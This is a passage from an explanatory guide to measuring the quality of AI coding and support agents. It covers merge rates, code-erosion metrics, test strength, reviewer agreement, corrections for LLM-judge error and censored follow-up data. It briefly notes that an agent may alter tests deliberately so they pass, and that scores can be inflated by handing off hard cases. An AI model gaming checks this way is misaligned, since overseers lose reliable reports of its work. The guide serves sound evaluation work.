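Acceptance varied with the project's record of merging agent pull requests. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The researchers found no link between acceptance and the tests or measurements that came with a fix. In one case, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, put duplicate results into a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it eight days later for inactivity. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same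 two lines, got a colleague's approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes later.

Acceptance is therefore also a proxy. It can add a person's judgment of whether the code is readable and fits the project, if that person looked at the code. Claims about speed still need to be checked by measurement. As an easy first check, a buyer can run the new tests on the old code, where a test of the claimed improvement should fail.

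### What a program can tell about structure

None of these checks directly measures how hard the code will be to change. The easiest way to try to estimate this is static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) applied static analysis to 438 pull requests in which agents had refactored code, or reorganized it without intending to change what it does. Of 2,528 files, 24.17% had more Pylint warnings than before, mostly about conventions such as overlong lines, and 4.7% had more security warnings. A machine-learned classifier found better modularity (roughly, how cleanly the code divides into separate parts) in 9.5% of commits, which are saved sets of changes. That is low for work meant to improve structure, though many of the changes were as small as a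 new variable name. Maintainers merged 73.5% of the pull requests, including 129 that had introduced new Pylint issues.

Results were similarly mixed for build files, the scripts that turn source code into a working program. In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) compared 945 build files before and after agents changed them. A checker found no problems in either version of 824 files. Agents introduced 364 problems across 66 files and improved 31 others. The most common new problem was failing to fix the version of an outside component, which lets the build change without anyone editing the file. Developers merged 61.4% of these pull requests, mostly without changing anything themselves. Both studies cover only agents' work, so they can't show whether people would have done better.

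An overlong line has little to do with the cost of the next change. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, use two measures that come closer. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they give each function $f$ a mass:

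$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function (roughly, one plus the number of decision points), and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and six functions with a complexity of 2 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72 and the small ones have a mass of 2 × √9 = 6 each, so erosion is 72/108, or 67%.

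Version A of the pricing rule has an erosion of zero because each of its functions makes a single decision. A duplicate detector might flag the repeated code if it counts copies that short, but no detector can determine whether the four prices are supposed to change together. If refunds followed a separate policy that happened to match the discount today, the duplication would be correct.

An expert who knows the store can settle that, but this takes time and experts sometimes disagree. Maintainers in the March 2026 study, for example, rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. A specific question, such as "what else must change if the threshold does?", probably gets more consistent answers than "is this good code?". Comparing two solutions may also help. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes. Both fixes in a pair came from the same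 agent and project, but one had been merged and the other rejected. Without being told the outcomes, the model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it replaced existing code while the other added new mechanisms. The model may have seen some of these public projects in training, so the result may overstate how well it judges unfamiliar code.

### Having someone else make the next change

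The most direct way to find out whether code is easy to change is to have someone change it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers were each randomly assigned one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. The researchers compared how long these new developers took and how their code scored on an automated quality measure.

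There was no significant difference on either measure. A further statistical analysis suggested that any benefit from the first developer's use of AI was small at most and very uncertain. Using an assistant had cut the median time for the first phase by 30.7%, and in this experiment that saving did not create visible extra work for the next developer.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI help always leaves messy code, but it is weaker evidence about agents. Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, when assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions in a chat, and a developer decided what went into the program. An agent that works unattended for an hour makes many of those decisions itself. The experiment also covered only one further round of changes, whereas the problems caused by duplicated rules and overgrown functions build up over many rounds.

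Orlanski and colleagues tested how agents handle repeated changes to their own code. Their benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in total. An agent writes a program in the first stage and extends it in each later one. It starts each stage without the earlier conversation, so its only record of its previous work is the code. The instructions describe what the program must do but leave its internal design to the agent, and the agent can't see the tests.

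In one problem, an agent builds a tool that searches source code. The tool handles only Python files at first. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, then come more advanced searches and automatic fixes, and the fifth stage adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent scatters Python-specific code through its first version, the first stage's tests won't reveal the flaw, but the agent will have to rewrite much of its code at the second stage and again at the fifth.

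None of the 15 models got through all the stages of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. That figure probably understates the quality of the work, because tests from earlier stages still apply and one early mistake can fail every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the new stage's tests were counted, and 66.8% when only the basic tests of each stage's main features were counted.

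Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Compared with 473 human-maintained Python projects, the agents' code was on average 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less. Instructions to write clean code produced a cleaner first version, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate. The instructions also raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1%.

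The average cost of a stage was 2.2 times as high at the end of a problem as at the start. Some of that increase would happen even with perfect code, because a larger program takes longer to read and later features may be harder, so the results don't prove that poor structure caused the extra cost. Researchers could isolate the effect of structure by giving the same late-stage request to an agent working on a clean program of the same size.

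A buyer can do something similar on a small scale. The store's definition of a finished change includes a next-change test that a program can run. This trial run alters the threshold in one place and checks for four new prices. For a larger piece of work, the store could ask a developer or an agent that had no part in it to make one plausible change, then record the time taken, the files touched and the tests broken. Someone other than the code's author should pick the change, and the author should not learn of it in advance. One trial can mislead, as the country-specific discount showed, so two or three different requests are better.

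### Can strong tests replace reading the code?

Some developers argue that all this inspection is a habit from the time when people wrote the code. In *The Kitchen Loop*, Roy (2026) argues that tests can become strong enough for developers to treat the code as a black box. Tests that an agent writes for its own functions aren't enough. In his own projects, 38 such tests passed while the feature they covered did not work at all. He wants end-to-end tests, which use the finished product as a customer would and compare the result with something the code's author can't fake. For financial software that moves money on a blockchain, his tests carry out the transactions on a copy of the chain and check the balances.

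Roy reports seven weeks of largely autonomous development on two products, with more than 1,094 merged pull requests at about $0.38 each and no regressions (working features that later broke). The record is impressive, but it is one developer's account of his own system, and "no regressions" means none that his own tests detected. Seven weeks is also a short time for judging how hard the code is to maintain. AI models other than the one that wrote the code still reviewed every change before it was merged, in place of people reading line by line.

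His argument works well for the pricing rule. Suppose an end-to-end test buys a $120 order, returns it and compares the payment with the refund. The test doesn't contain the threshold, so nobody has to update it when the threshold changes. If a developer raises the threshold but forgets the refund calculator, the test fails within minutes because the customer pays $120 and gets $108 back. Version A still needs four edits where version B needs one, but the expensive mistake went unnoticed for a year, and this test would have prevented it.

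Making the changes still costs money, but a buyer may not care that a change takes four edits if agents do all the future work cheaply. The rising cost per stage in *SlopCodeBench* is a reason to doubt that the work will stay cheap, though not a strong one, because the programs also grew. A buyer who expects people to take over the code has more reason to have people read it.

The argument for relying on tests also depends on who writes them. Earlier research had found that many AI-written tests did not run. *Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) compared tests from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks, with tests from Django and Pandas, large and mature projects written mainly by people.

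Leith's first method undoes a code change but keeps the test that came with it, then checks that the test fails. The other two insert small artificial faults and count how many the test catches. In the pricing rule, such a fault might replace "more than 100" with "100 or more". The store's tests would catch that fault because a $100 order would get a discount, but they would miss one that changed the threshold to 150.

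| Measure | Claude-written (Extractor) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the original change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Faults caught in the lines of that change | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Faults caught in any code the test is meant to cover | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

On the first measure, Leith can rule out with 95% confidence that the Claude-written tests are more than 3.3 percentage points worse than Django's or more than 1.4 points worse than Pandas's. The main comparison uses only one AI-written project. Leith added two others, but it is less clear how much people had revised the tests in those projects.

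This result is compatible with *Merged, Not Measured*. Leith left out tests that should pass both before and after a change. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 21 of the 30 merged fixes had no performance test, so their tests could at most confirm that the software still gave the same answers. The weakness in agents' testing is what they leave untested, since they seem able to write good tests of what they set out to test.

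There is another fault that Leith's method can't detect. Suppose the agent misreads "above $100" as "$100 or more" and writes both the code and the test on that reading. The test expects a discount on a $100 order, passes, and fails as it should when somebody removes the rule. It would count as an effective test of the wrong rule. Someone other than the author therefore has to supply the expected results, at least for the cases that matter most. (An agent may also alter tests deliberately to make them pass, which needs separate safeguards.)

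### Double-checking a sample

A buyer who can't afford to review everything can still estimate how far to trust the tests. The following procedure borrows its main features from the maintainer study:

1. Write down what makes a patch acceptable before anyone sees the results, including one or two likely next changes.
2. Sort the patches into those that passed the tests and those that failed, and draw a random sample from each group.
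3. Hide the author and the test result from the reviewers, and mix in some human-written changes that the team has already accepted.
4. Have the reviewers accept or reject each patch and give a reason. For patches that passed, also run the new tests on the old code.
5. For a few of the accepted patches, have someone else make the next change.
6. Scale the results of each sample up to the size of its group.

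Suppose an agent has written 200 patches, and suppose for the moment that the reviewers' verdicts are always right. If they reviewed all 200, they would find this:

| | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Failed the tests | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 63 | 137 | 200 |

In this invented example, 60% of the patches pass the tests, but only 31.5% are acceptable. A patch that passed has a 50% chance of being acceptable, compared with 3.75% for one that failed. Failing the tests is therefore much stronger evidence that a patch is bad than passing them is that it is good. A buyer with this table could safely send failed patches back to the agent without a review and spend the reviewers' time on the ones that passed.

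In practice the buyer sees only samples. Say the reviewers accept 20 of the 40 passing patches they examine, and one of the 20 failing patches. Applying those rates to all 120 patches that passed and all 80 that failed gives an estimate of 64 acceptable patches, close to the true 63. But with only 40 passing patches reviewed, the share of all passing patches that are acceptable could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%.

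The sample of failed patches is even less reliable. If three of the 80 failed patches are good, a random sample of 20 will miss all three about 42% of the time, and the buyer could wrongly conclude that the tests never reject good work. This mistake matters more as the agent improves, because unfair tests then cause a larger share of its failures. A new sample is worth drawing whenever the agent, the tests or the type of work changes.

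The human-written changes from step 3 show how strict the reviewers are. If the reviewers reject many changes that the team accepted, some of the 60 patches that passed the tests but were judged "not acceptable" may be fine. The buyer then has to correct for the reviewers' errors before concluding that the tests missed bad patches.

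## Grading work on which reviewers disagree

Reviewers' verdicts are imperfect measurements too. The maintainers, for example, rejected human patches that their own projects had merged. The way to improve these verdicts depends on why reviewers disagree.

Reviewers may disagree because one was careless and missed a fault in the fortieth patch of the day. They may also disagree because the standard is unclear. If they are asked to check for "a complete answer", one may expect the refund reply to name the card while another doesn't. Or they may want different things. Two developers may agree about what the pricing code does and what the instructions mean, and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to have four copies of that code.

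A buyer can often tell these causes apart by giving reviewers some of the same cases again a few weeks later. A reviewer who reverses a verdict was probably careless or unsure, and shorter sessions or a second reading should help. If two reviewers stick to opposite verdicts, the buyer should ask for their reasons. They may have read an instruction differently, in which case it needs rewriting. If they agree on what the instruction means and on the facts, they disagree because they value different things.

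Extra reviewers reduce careless errors because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But extra reviewers can't settle a difference in values. Suppose 60% of the store's customers prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a full explanation. A random panel of three customers will favor the short answer 65% of the time, so the next panel could easily favor the full explanation. A panel of a thousand would almost always favor the short answer, but 40% of customers still wouldn't get the answer they prefer. An average score hides this disagreement, since 3 out of 5 can mean that everyone was lukewarm or that half were delighted and half annoyed. The buyer has to decide whose preference counts, perhaps that of the developers who will maintain the code, and keep a record of the split.

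### Setting up the grading

A rubric is a written set of questions that reviewers answer about every case. The best questions are about facts a reviewer can look up, such as whether the agent confirmed which card would receive the money.

A rubric can also leave out the faults that matter most. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored test conversations on brand voice, personalization and understanding what the customer wanted. People who read the same kind of conversations found 30 recurring problems. The rubric had no category for half of them, such as losing track of the cart. In one batch with nine recurring problems, the automated check caught two.

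The judge had recorded many of these faults. Across 220 conversations it wrote 114 notes about errors in the cart or in confirming the order, and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes made a conversation fail, because the pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores, only technical failures and a few fixed rules. This is one company's account of its own system, but any buyer can make the same mistake. A rubric needs a category for serious faults that nobody foresaw, and someone has to act on what reviewers put there.

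Grading also needs an overall verdict. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including design and architecture. It found that work could satisfy every item on a detailed rubric and still fall short of professional standards. Its reviewers instead judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work. A buyer can ask reviewers for both a verdict and detailed rubric answers, and use the answers to explain the verdict.

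Reviewers should not know who made the work or how its maker scored before. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), 18 language models graded 3,000 real support transcripts, then graded them again after changes to details that shouldn't matter, such as the support worker's name or how often they said "please". Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Information about past performance had the largest effect, flipping up to 16.4%. The graders here were models, but people may well be swayed in similar ways, and hiding past scores takes almost no effort.

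Blinding is rarely complete. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, had professionals compare AI work with that of human experts after model names were removed from the files. But OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers left these clues in place because removing them would have changed the work.

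Two reviewers should grade a random share of the cases without seeing each other's verdicts. The buyer can also mix in cases of known quality, such as a patch with a planted fault or a merged change that has worked well for a year. If only one reviewer misses the planted fault, that reviewer was probably careless, but if most reviewers miss it, the rubric probably doesn't tell them to look for it.

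When two reviewers disagree on a case, it goes to a third, who should not see the earlier verdicts. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and errs independently, the first two disagree on 32% of cases, so the buyer pays for an average of 2.32 reviews per case instead of three. In another 4% of cases, the first two make the same mistake, so the third reviewer never sees the case.

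*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at the digital bank Nubank. Three analysts graded every case, each explaining their verdict in writing, and the majority decided. Without such explanations, a buyer can't tell whether reviewers disagree because the standard is unclear or because their values differ.

### Agreement beyond chance

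Suppose two reviewers each grade the same 100 patches:

| | Reviewer B accepts | Reviewer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A accepts** | 40 | 15 |
| **Reviewer A rejects** | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 patches. But they would agree on many even if both were guessing, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer accepts 55% of the patches. Two people who accepted 55% at random would both accept 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the patches and both reject 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%. They would therefore agree on 50.5%, which is $p_e$. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, which means the reviewers achieved 39% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as a sign that reviewers apply a well-defined standard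 consistently.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. If both reviewers accept the same 90 of the 100 patches and each accepts a different five of the other ten, they agree on 90%. But each accepts 95%, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is slightly negative. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings of one quality that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. A buyer should therefore ask for the four counts in the table as well as kappa.

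High raw agreement can be just as misleading. In the *Remote Labor Index*, reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time on whether work was acceptable. But the best agent in that October 2025 study completed only 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, so almost every verdict was a rejection. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. On comparisons with three possible answers, the reviewers agreed 56.9% of the time.

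### Scores and side-by-side choices

Reviewers can score each piece of work separately or choose the better of two. Scores from different reviewers are hard to compare because people use scales differently, so one reviewer's 4 may be another's 3. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people and an automated grader scored the same ten answers to business cases, and the human scores varied a lot. Two people's scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a person and the automated grader. With just ten answers, the gap between those figures means little.

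Reviewers can avoid the problem of scales by comparing pieces of work side by side. Patwardhan and colleagues used this method for 220 tasks from 44 occupations, asking professionals with years of experience to rank unlabeled pieces of work. These experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Chance alone would give 50% if both answers were equally common.

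The method takes a lot of expert time. Each comparison took over an hour, and each model needed nine per task, or 1,980 in all. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one expert. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend experts over their automated grader.

Choosing the better of two pieces of work also doesn't show whether either is good enough. Side-by-side choices suit a buyer picking between two agents, but a buyer deciding whether to pay for a job needs an accept-or-reject verdict. Asking reviewers whether the piece they prefer is acceptable provides both the comparison and the verdict.

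Preferred work doesn't always produce better outcomes either. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, compared two versions of a support agent for a company's referral program. An LLM judge, which the researchers had calibrated against human choices, preferred the version that imitated the style of the company's support workers in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With real customers, that version closed 78.6% of conversations without a support worker, and the other closed 84.4%. (Closing a conversation is also only a proxy for solving the problem.)

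### Correcting for reviewers' errors

If a buyer knows how often reviewers err, it can estimate the true share of good work from their verdicts. Let $q$ be that share, $s$ the rate at which reviewers accept good work, and $f$ the rate at which they accept bad work. Accepted work is made up of good work that reviewers rightly accepted and bad work that they let through:

$$\text{observed acceptance} = s\,q + f\,(1 - q)$$

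Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{\text{observed acceptance} - f}{s - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose reviewers accept 34% of an agent's patches and are known to accept 68% of good ones. If they never accept a bad patch, $q$ is 0.34/0.68 = 50%. The maintainer study makes this adjustment. But if they accept one bad patch in ten, $q$ is 0.24/0.58, or about 41%, and if they accept one in five, it is about 29%. The buyer can estimate $s$ from human patches that a project has already merged, but to estimate $f$ it also needs patches that it knows are bad.

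If a judge's errors aren't corrected for, low success rates are overstated and high ones understated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. This judge accepts 60% of answers when half are good, and 84% when 90% are good. An agent that improved from 50% to 90% good answers would therefore appear to have gained 24 percentage points instead of 40.

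The correction becomes unreliable when reviewers can barely tell good work from bad. Each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes $1/(s-f)$ points of error in the estimate. That is 1.7 points if $s$ is 0.68 and $f$ is 0.10, but 10 points if they are 0.60 and 0.50. If a check never flags anything, as with the ordering agent's pass-or-fail check in those 220 conversations, the correction cannot produce a useful estimate.

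Comparisons need extra care because a judge may be more lenient toward one kind of work than another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects each group's scores separately. In one of its comparisons, changing seven of the 600 labels would have erased the measured difference. If errors could move each group's score by up to five points, only the largest of the paper's three measured differences would be certain to keep its direction.

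The correction estimates how much of the work is good, but does not show which pieces the reviewers misjudged. It also assumes there is a right answer. When reviewers want different things, nobody can say which verdict is wrong until the buyer chooses a standard.

### Language models as judges

People review fewer than 5% of conversations in a typical contact center, according to Mayilvaghanan and colleagues. An LLM judge can read all of them cheaply. On *Terminal-Bench*, for example, each AI critic cost only a few cents a trial. Finding out how often the judge is right costs more. Nubank's analysts gave 6,390 verdicts on 2,130 cases to build five judges, although Gupta and colleagues say a few hundred good labels are enough for one judge.

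LLM judges can be biased toward whichever answer comes first, longer answers, and answers from their own model. Showing each pair in both orders, as Stoianov and colleagues did, exposes the bias toward the first answer. Judges are also sensitive to the wording of the rubric. In one test at Nubank, a judge with short, hand-written instructions was right on 68.9% of cases, less than the 77.8% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. After an automated search for better instructions, it was right on 88.9%. The test had only about 27 cases, so that is just three more correct than always giving the most common answer. Across four tests, judges with improved instructions matched the analysts in 73% to 89% of cases.

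The choice of model can change the result even more than the wording. Stoianov and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and had them check the same answers from two versions of the referral agent. The share of answers they flagged as unsupported or against the rules varied widely:

| Version of the agent | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge |
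|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.6% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Final | 8.6% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

All four judges ranked the two versions the same way, so a buyer could have used any judge to choose between them. But if a contract promised an error rate below 5%, whether a version met it would depend on which judge the parties had agreed to use.

The same study also compared the GPT-5.5 judge with human quality reviewers on 1,025 answers. Three to five people reviewed each answer, and the researchers counted it as faulty if any of them flagged an error. The judge found 74% of the faulty answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were faulty by that standard. Judge and reviewers agreed on 71.6% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.378. The researchers then examined all 291 disagreements:

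| What they found | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge missed a real error | 103 |
| Reviewers flagged currency symbols that their own software had garbled | 70 |
| The judge flagged an unsupported but harmless statement | 67 |
| Reviewers missed an omission that the judge caught | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

After the researchers corrected the labels for the garbled symbols and the missed omissions, agreement rose to 82.3% and kappa to 0.619. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they changed labels only where the judge and reviewers had disagreed, and they were auditing their own judge. Regrading would not resolve the disagreement over the 67 harmless statements, because the judge was told to count every unsupported statement as an error, while the reviewers cared about whether it hurt the customer. The company has to decide which standard it wants.

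### When judge and worker make the same mistakes

Blind spots that a judge shares with the agent can distort even a corrected estimate. Suppose an agent solves 80% of its tickets, and the judge accepts 95% of good answers and normally 10% of bad ones. But half of this agent's bad answers come from a misreading of the refund policy that the judge shares, so the judge accepts all of that half. For this agent, the share of bad answers the judge accepts, $f$, is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55. The judge accepts 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.20, or 87%, of all the agent's answers. A buyer who corrects that figure using the usual $f$ of 0.10 gets an estimate of 91%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 87%.

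Agreement between several LLM judges is weak evidence that their grades are correct. In Gupta and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and o3 reached a kappa of 0.95 with each other on one of Nubank's tests when given the improved instructions. On the same test, GPT-4.1-mini, the model whose accuracy the study reports, matched the analysts in only 82% of cases. All seven models compared in the study came from OpenAI, so their agreement could reflect shared habits as well as clear instructions.

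A judge from the same model family as the agent can also be stricter than other judges. One version of the referral agent had learned from answers written by GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 flagged far more of that agent's answers than the Kimi and DeepSeek judges did. Buyers can't predict the size or direction of the bias from the model's name, so they have to measure it. The safest way is to have people grade a sample of the agent's own work. Giving the judge evidence that the agent didn't have, such as payment records, also helps, because a misreading shared by the judge and the agent is then more likely to conflict with the evidence.

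### Calibrating a judge on human grades

To calibrate an AI judge, the buyer compares its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 human-labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8%). The paper then used these rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming the same rates applied to all of them.

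Even with a judge this accurate, estimates of rare events depend heavily on the exact false-alarm rate. The judge wrongly called 3 of the 94 pairs that were not similar "similar", a rate of 3.2%. At that rate, if it called 5% of pairs similar, most of those would be false alarms and the corrected figure would be about 2%. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the corrected figure would be 4.6%.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a small human-graded sample with many cheap verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a version that can be written as

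$$\hat{q} = \bar{h}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_{\text{all}} - \bar{j}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{h}_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of the sample that people accept, and the two $\bar{j}$ terms are the judge's acceptance rates on the large set and on the sample. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's verdicts count. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 5,000 conversations. People grade a separate random sample of 200 and accept 70%, while the judge accepts 78% of the same 200. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 70% + (80% − 78%) = 72%. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample was 8 points higher than people's, so the method subtracts 8 points from its 80% rate on the large set.

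How much this helps depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual cases. The 200 human grades alone give a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points. With the best choice of $\lambda$, a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of cases cuts the margin to about 4.2 points, but one that disagrees on 20% cuts it only to about 5.6. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ should be close to zero, and the estimate comes almost entirely from the human grades.

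The formula with $s$ and $f$ has no such fallback, and with a weak judge it can do worse than human grading alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when using human grades for calibration is better than using them directly. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time on both good and bad work when half the work is good, and about 93% of the time when 90% is good. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

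The correction with $s$ and $f$ works better when the agent's success rate changes. Suppose people graded the sample when half the answers were good. The judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones then overstated the success rate by 10 points. The agent later improves until 90% of its answers are good, and the judge accepts 84%. Prediction-powered inference with the old sample and $\lambda = 1$ subtracts 10 points and gives 74%. The correction with $s$ and $f$ gives the correct rate, (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 90%. But this works only if $s$ and $f$ haven't changed. If the improved agent's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, $f$ rises and both methods need a new sample.

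### Customer ratings

Customers are reviewers too, but they choose whether to respond. Suppose 17% of customers rate a conversation, which was the response rate in an experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, and 60% of those who do are satisfied. Satisfied respondents then make up 0.17 × 0.60 = 10.2% of all customers. The overall share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from about 10%, if none of the 83% who didn't respond were satisfied, to about 93%, if all of them were.

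These are extremes, but the true figure may not be near 60%. Delighted and angry customers may respond more often than everyone else, and shoppers who have given up may not respond at all. More voluntary responses narrow the range only slowly, because its width equals the share of customers who didn't respond.

Contacting a random sample of the silent customers works much better. Suppose the store calls 100 of them and reaches 70, of whom 49 are satisfied. Between 49 and 79 of the 100 are satisfied, depending on the 30 it couldn't reach. If the same range holds for all the silent customers, between 51% and 76% of all customers are satisfied. This range doesn't allow for chance differences between the sample and the rest of the silent customers.

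Ratings also depend on which customers the agent keeps. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff. In an invented example, an agent satisfies 80% of 60 customers with easy problems and 30% of 40 customers with hard ones, or 60% overall. If it hands over all the hard cases, its own score rises to 80% although its answers are no better. The store should therefore also calculate a score for the whole service that includes ratings from the customers who were handed over.

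Ratings also depend on when the survey arrives, and most arrive as soon as the conversation ends. The shopper waiting for her refund might have given the agent five stars on the first day and one star on the sixth.

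## Measuring results that arrive late

A buyer who wants to know whether the shopper's refund arrived has to wait, and should decide in advance how long. A short follow-up window misses failures that take longer to appear, but a long one delays every decision that depends on the result and includes events unrelated to the agent's work.

### Choosing the follow-up window

The window should at least run past any deadline the agent promised. The store's agent told the shopper to expect her money within five days, so she has no reason to complain on day three. The 24-hour and 72-hour windows in providers' terms end before she could know anything was wrong. The experiment at Alibaba counted repeat contacts for seven days, which would be just long enough to include her if she contacted the store again on day six.

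Many failures in code also take more than a few days to appear. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from five coding agents and looked for later pull requests that fixed them. About half of the merges that needed a fix within 30 days got it in the first week, so a one-week window would have missed the rest.

The same study shows how much unrelated activity a 30-day window collects. The researchers first listed every later pull request that was labeled "fix" and edited one of the same files. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 22.9% had at least one such candidate fix. People and an LLM judge then checked whether each candidate corrected something the original change had introduced, and the figure fell to 4.5%. A buyer who counted every candidate would have overstated the failure rate about fivefold.

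A long window also leaves out the newest work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could use only pull requests merged at least 30 days before their data ended, which left 4,505 of 6,774. Only 63 of Claude Code's 130 pull requests remained, because most were too recent. A buyer who has just changed agents has the same problem, because the new agent's work matters most and has the shortest history.

A store can use its own records to choose a reasonable window. It takes tickets that closed several months ago and counts how many of those customers wrote again on each day after closing. Messages about the original problem are common at first, then become rarer, while unrelated messages, such as questions about a new order, continue at a steady rate. Once the daily count levels off, waiting longer adds mostly unrelated messages. Suppose 14% of customers write again about the same problem within 60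 days, and 2% a week write about something else. Over the same 60 days, about 16% will write about something else, so a store that can't distinguish the two will count more false failures than real ones. Matching messages by order number removes most of the false ones.

No fixed waiting period suits the pricing rule, because its fault appears only when somebody changes the threshold, which could happen next week or in three years. The buyer can count changes instead of days, for example by checking whether the next two changes to the pricing rules caused a fault. The next-change test brings such a change forward to the day of delivery.

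### Tickets that are too recent to count

On any day, the store will have closed some tickets too recently to have watched them for the whole window. A ticket that closed three days ago and hasn't reopened is not yet a success, because the store knows only that nothing went wrong in the first three days. Statisticians call such a case censored.

Suppose a store has closed 1,000 tickets and wants to know how many reopen within seven days. By day 3, 60 have reopened. Another 400 are still closed, but the store has watched them for only three days. Of the remaining 540, 27 reopen between day 3 and day 7.

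Dividing the 87 reopened tickets by all 1,000 gives 8.7%, which is too low because it treats the 400 recent tickets as if they had already lasted a week. Leaving those 400 out gives 87/600, or 14.5%, which is too high because it drops recent tickets that have gone well so far but keeps those that have already failed.

The Kaplan-Meier method uses each ticket for as long as the store has watched it. It splits the week into steps, calculates the share of tickets that get through each step, and multiplies the shares:

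$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

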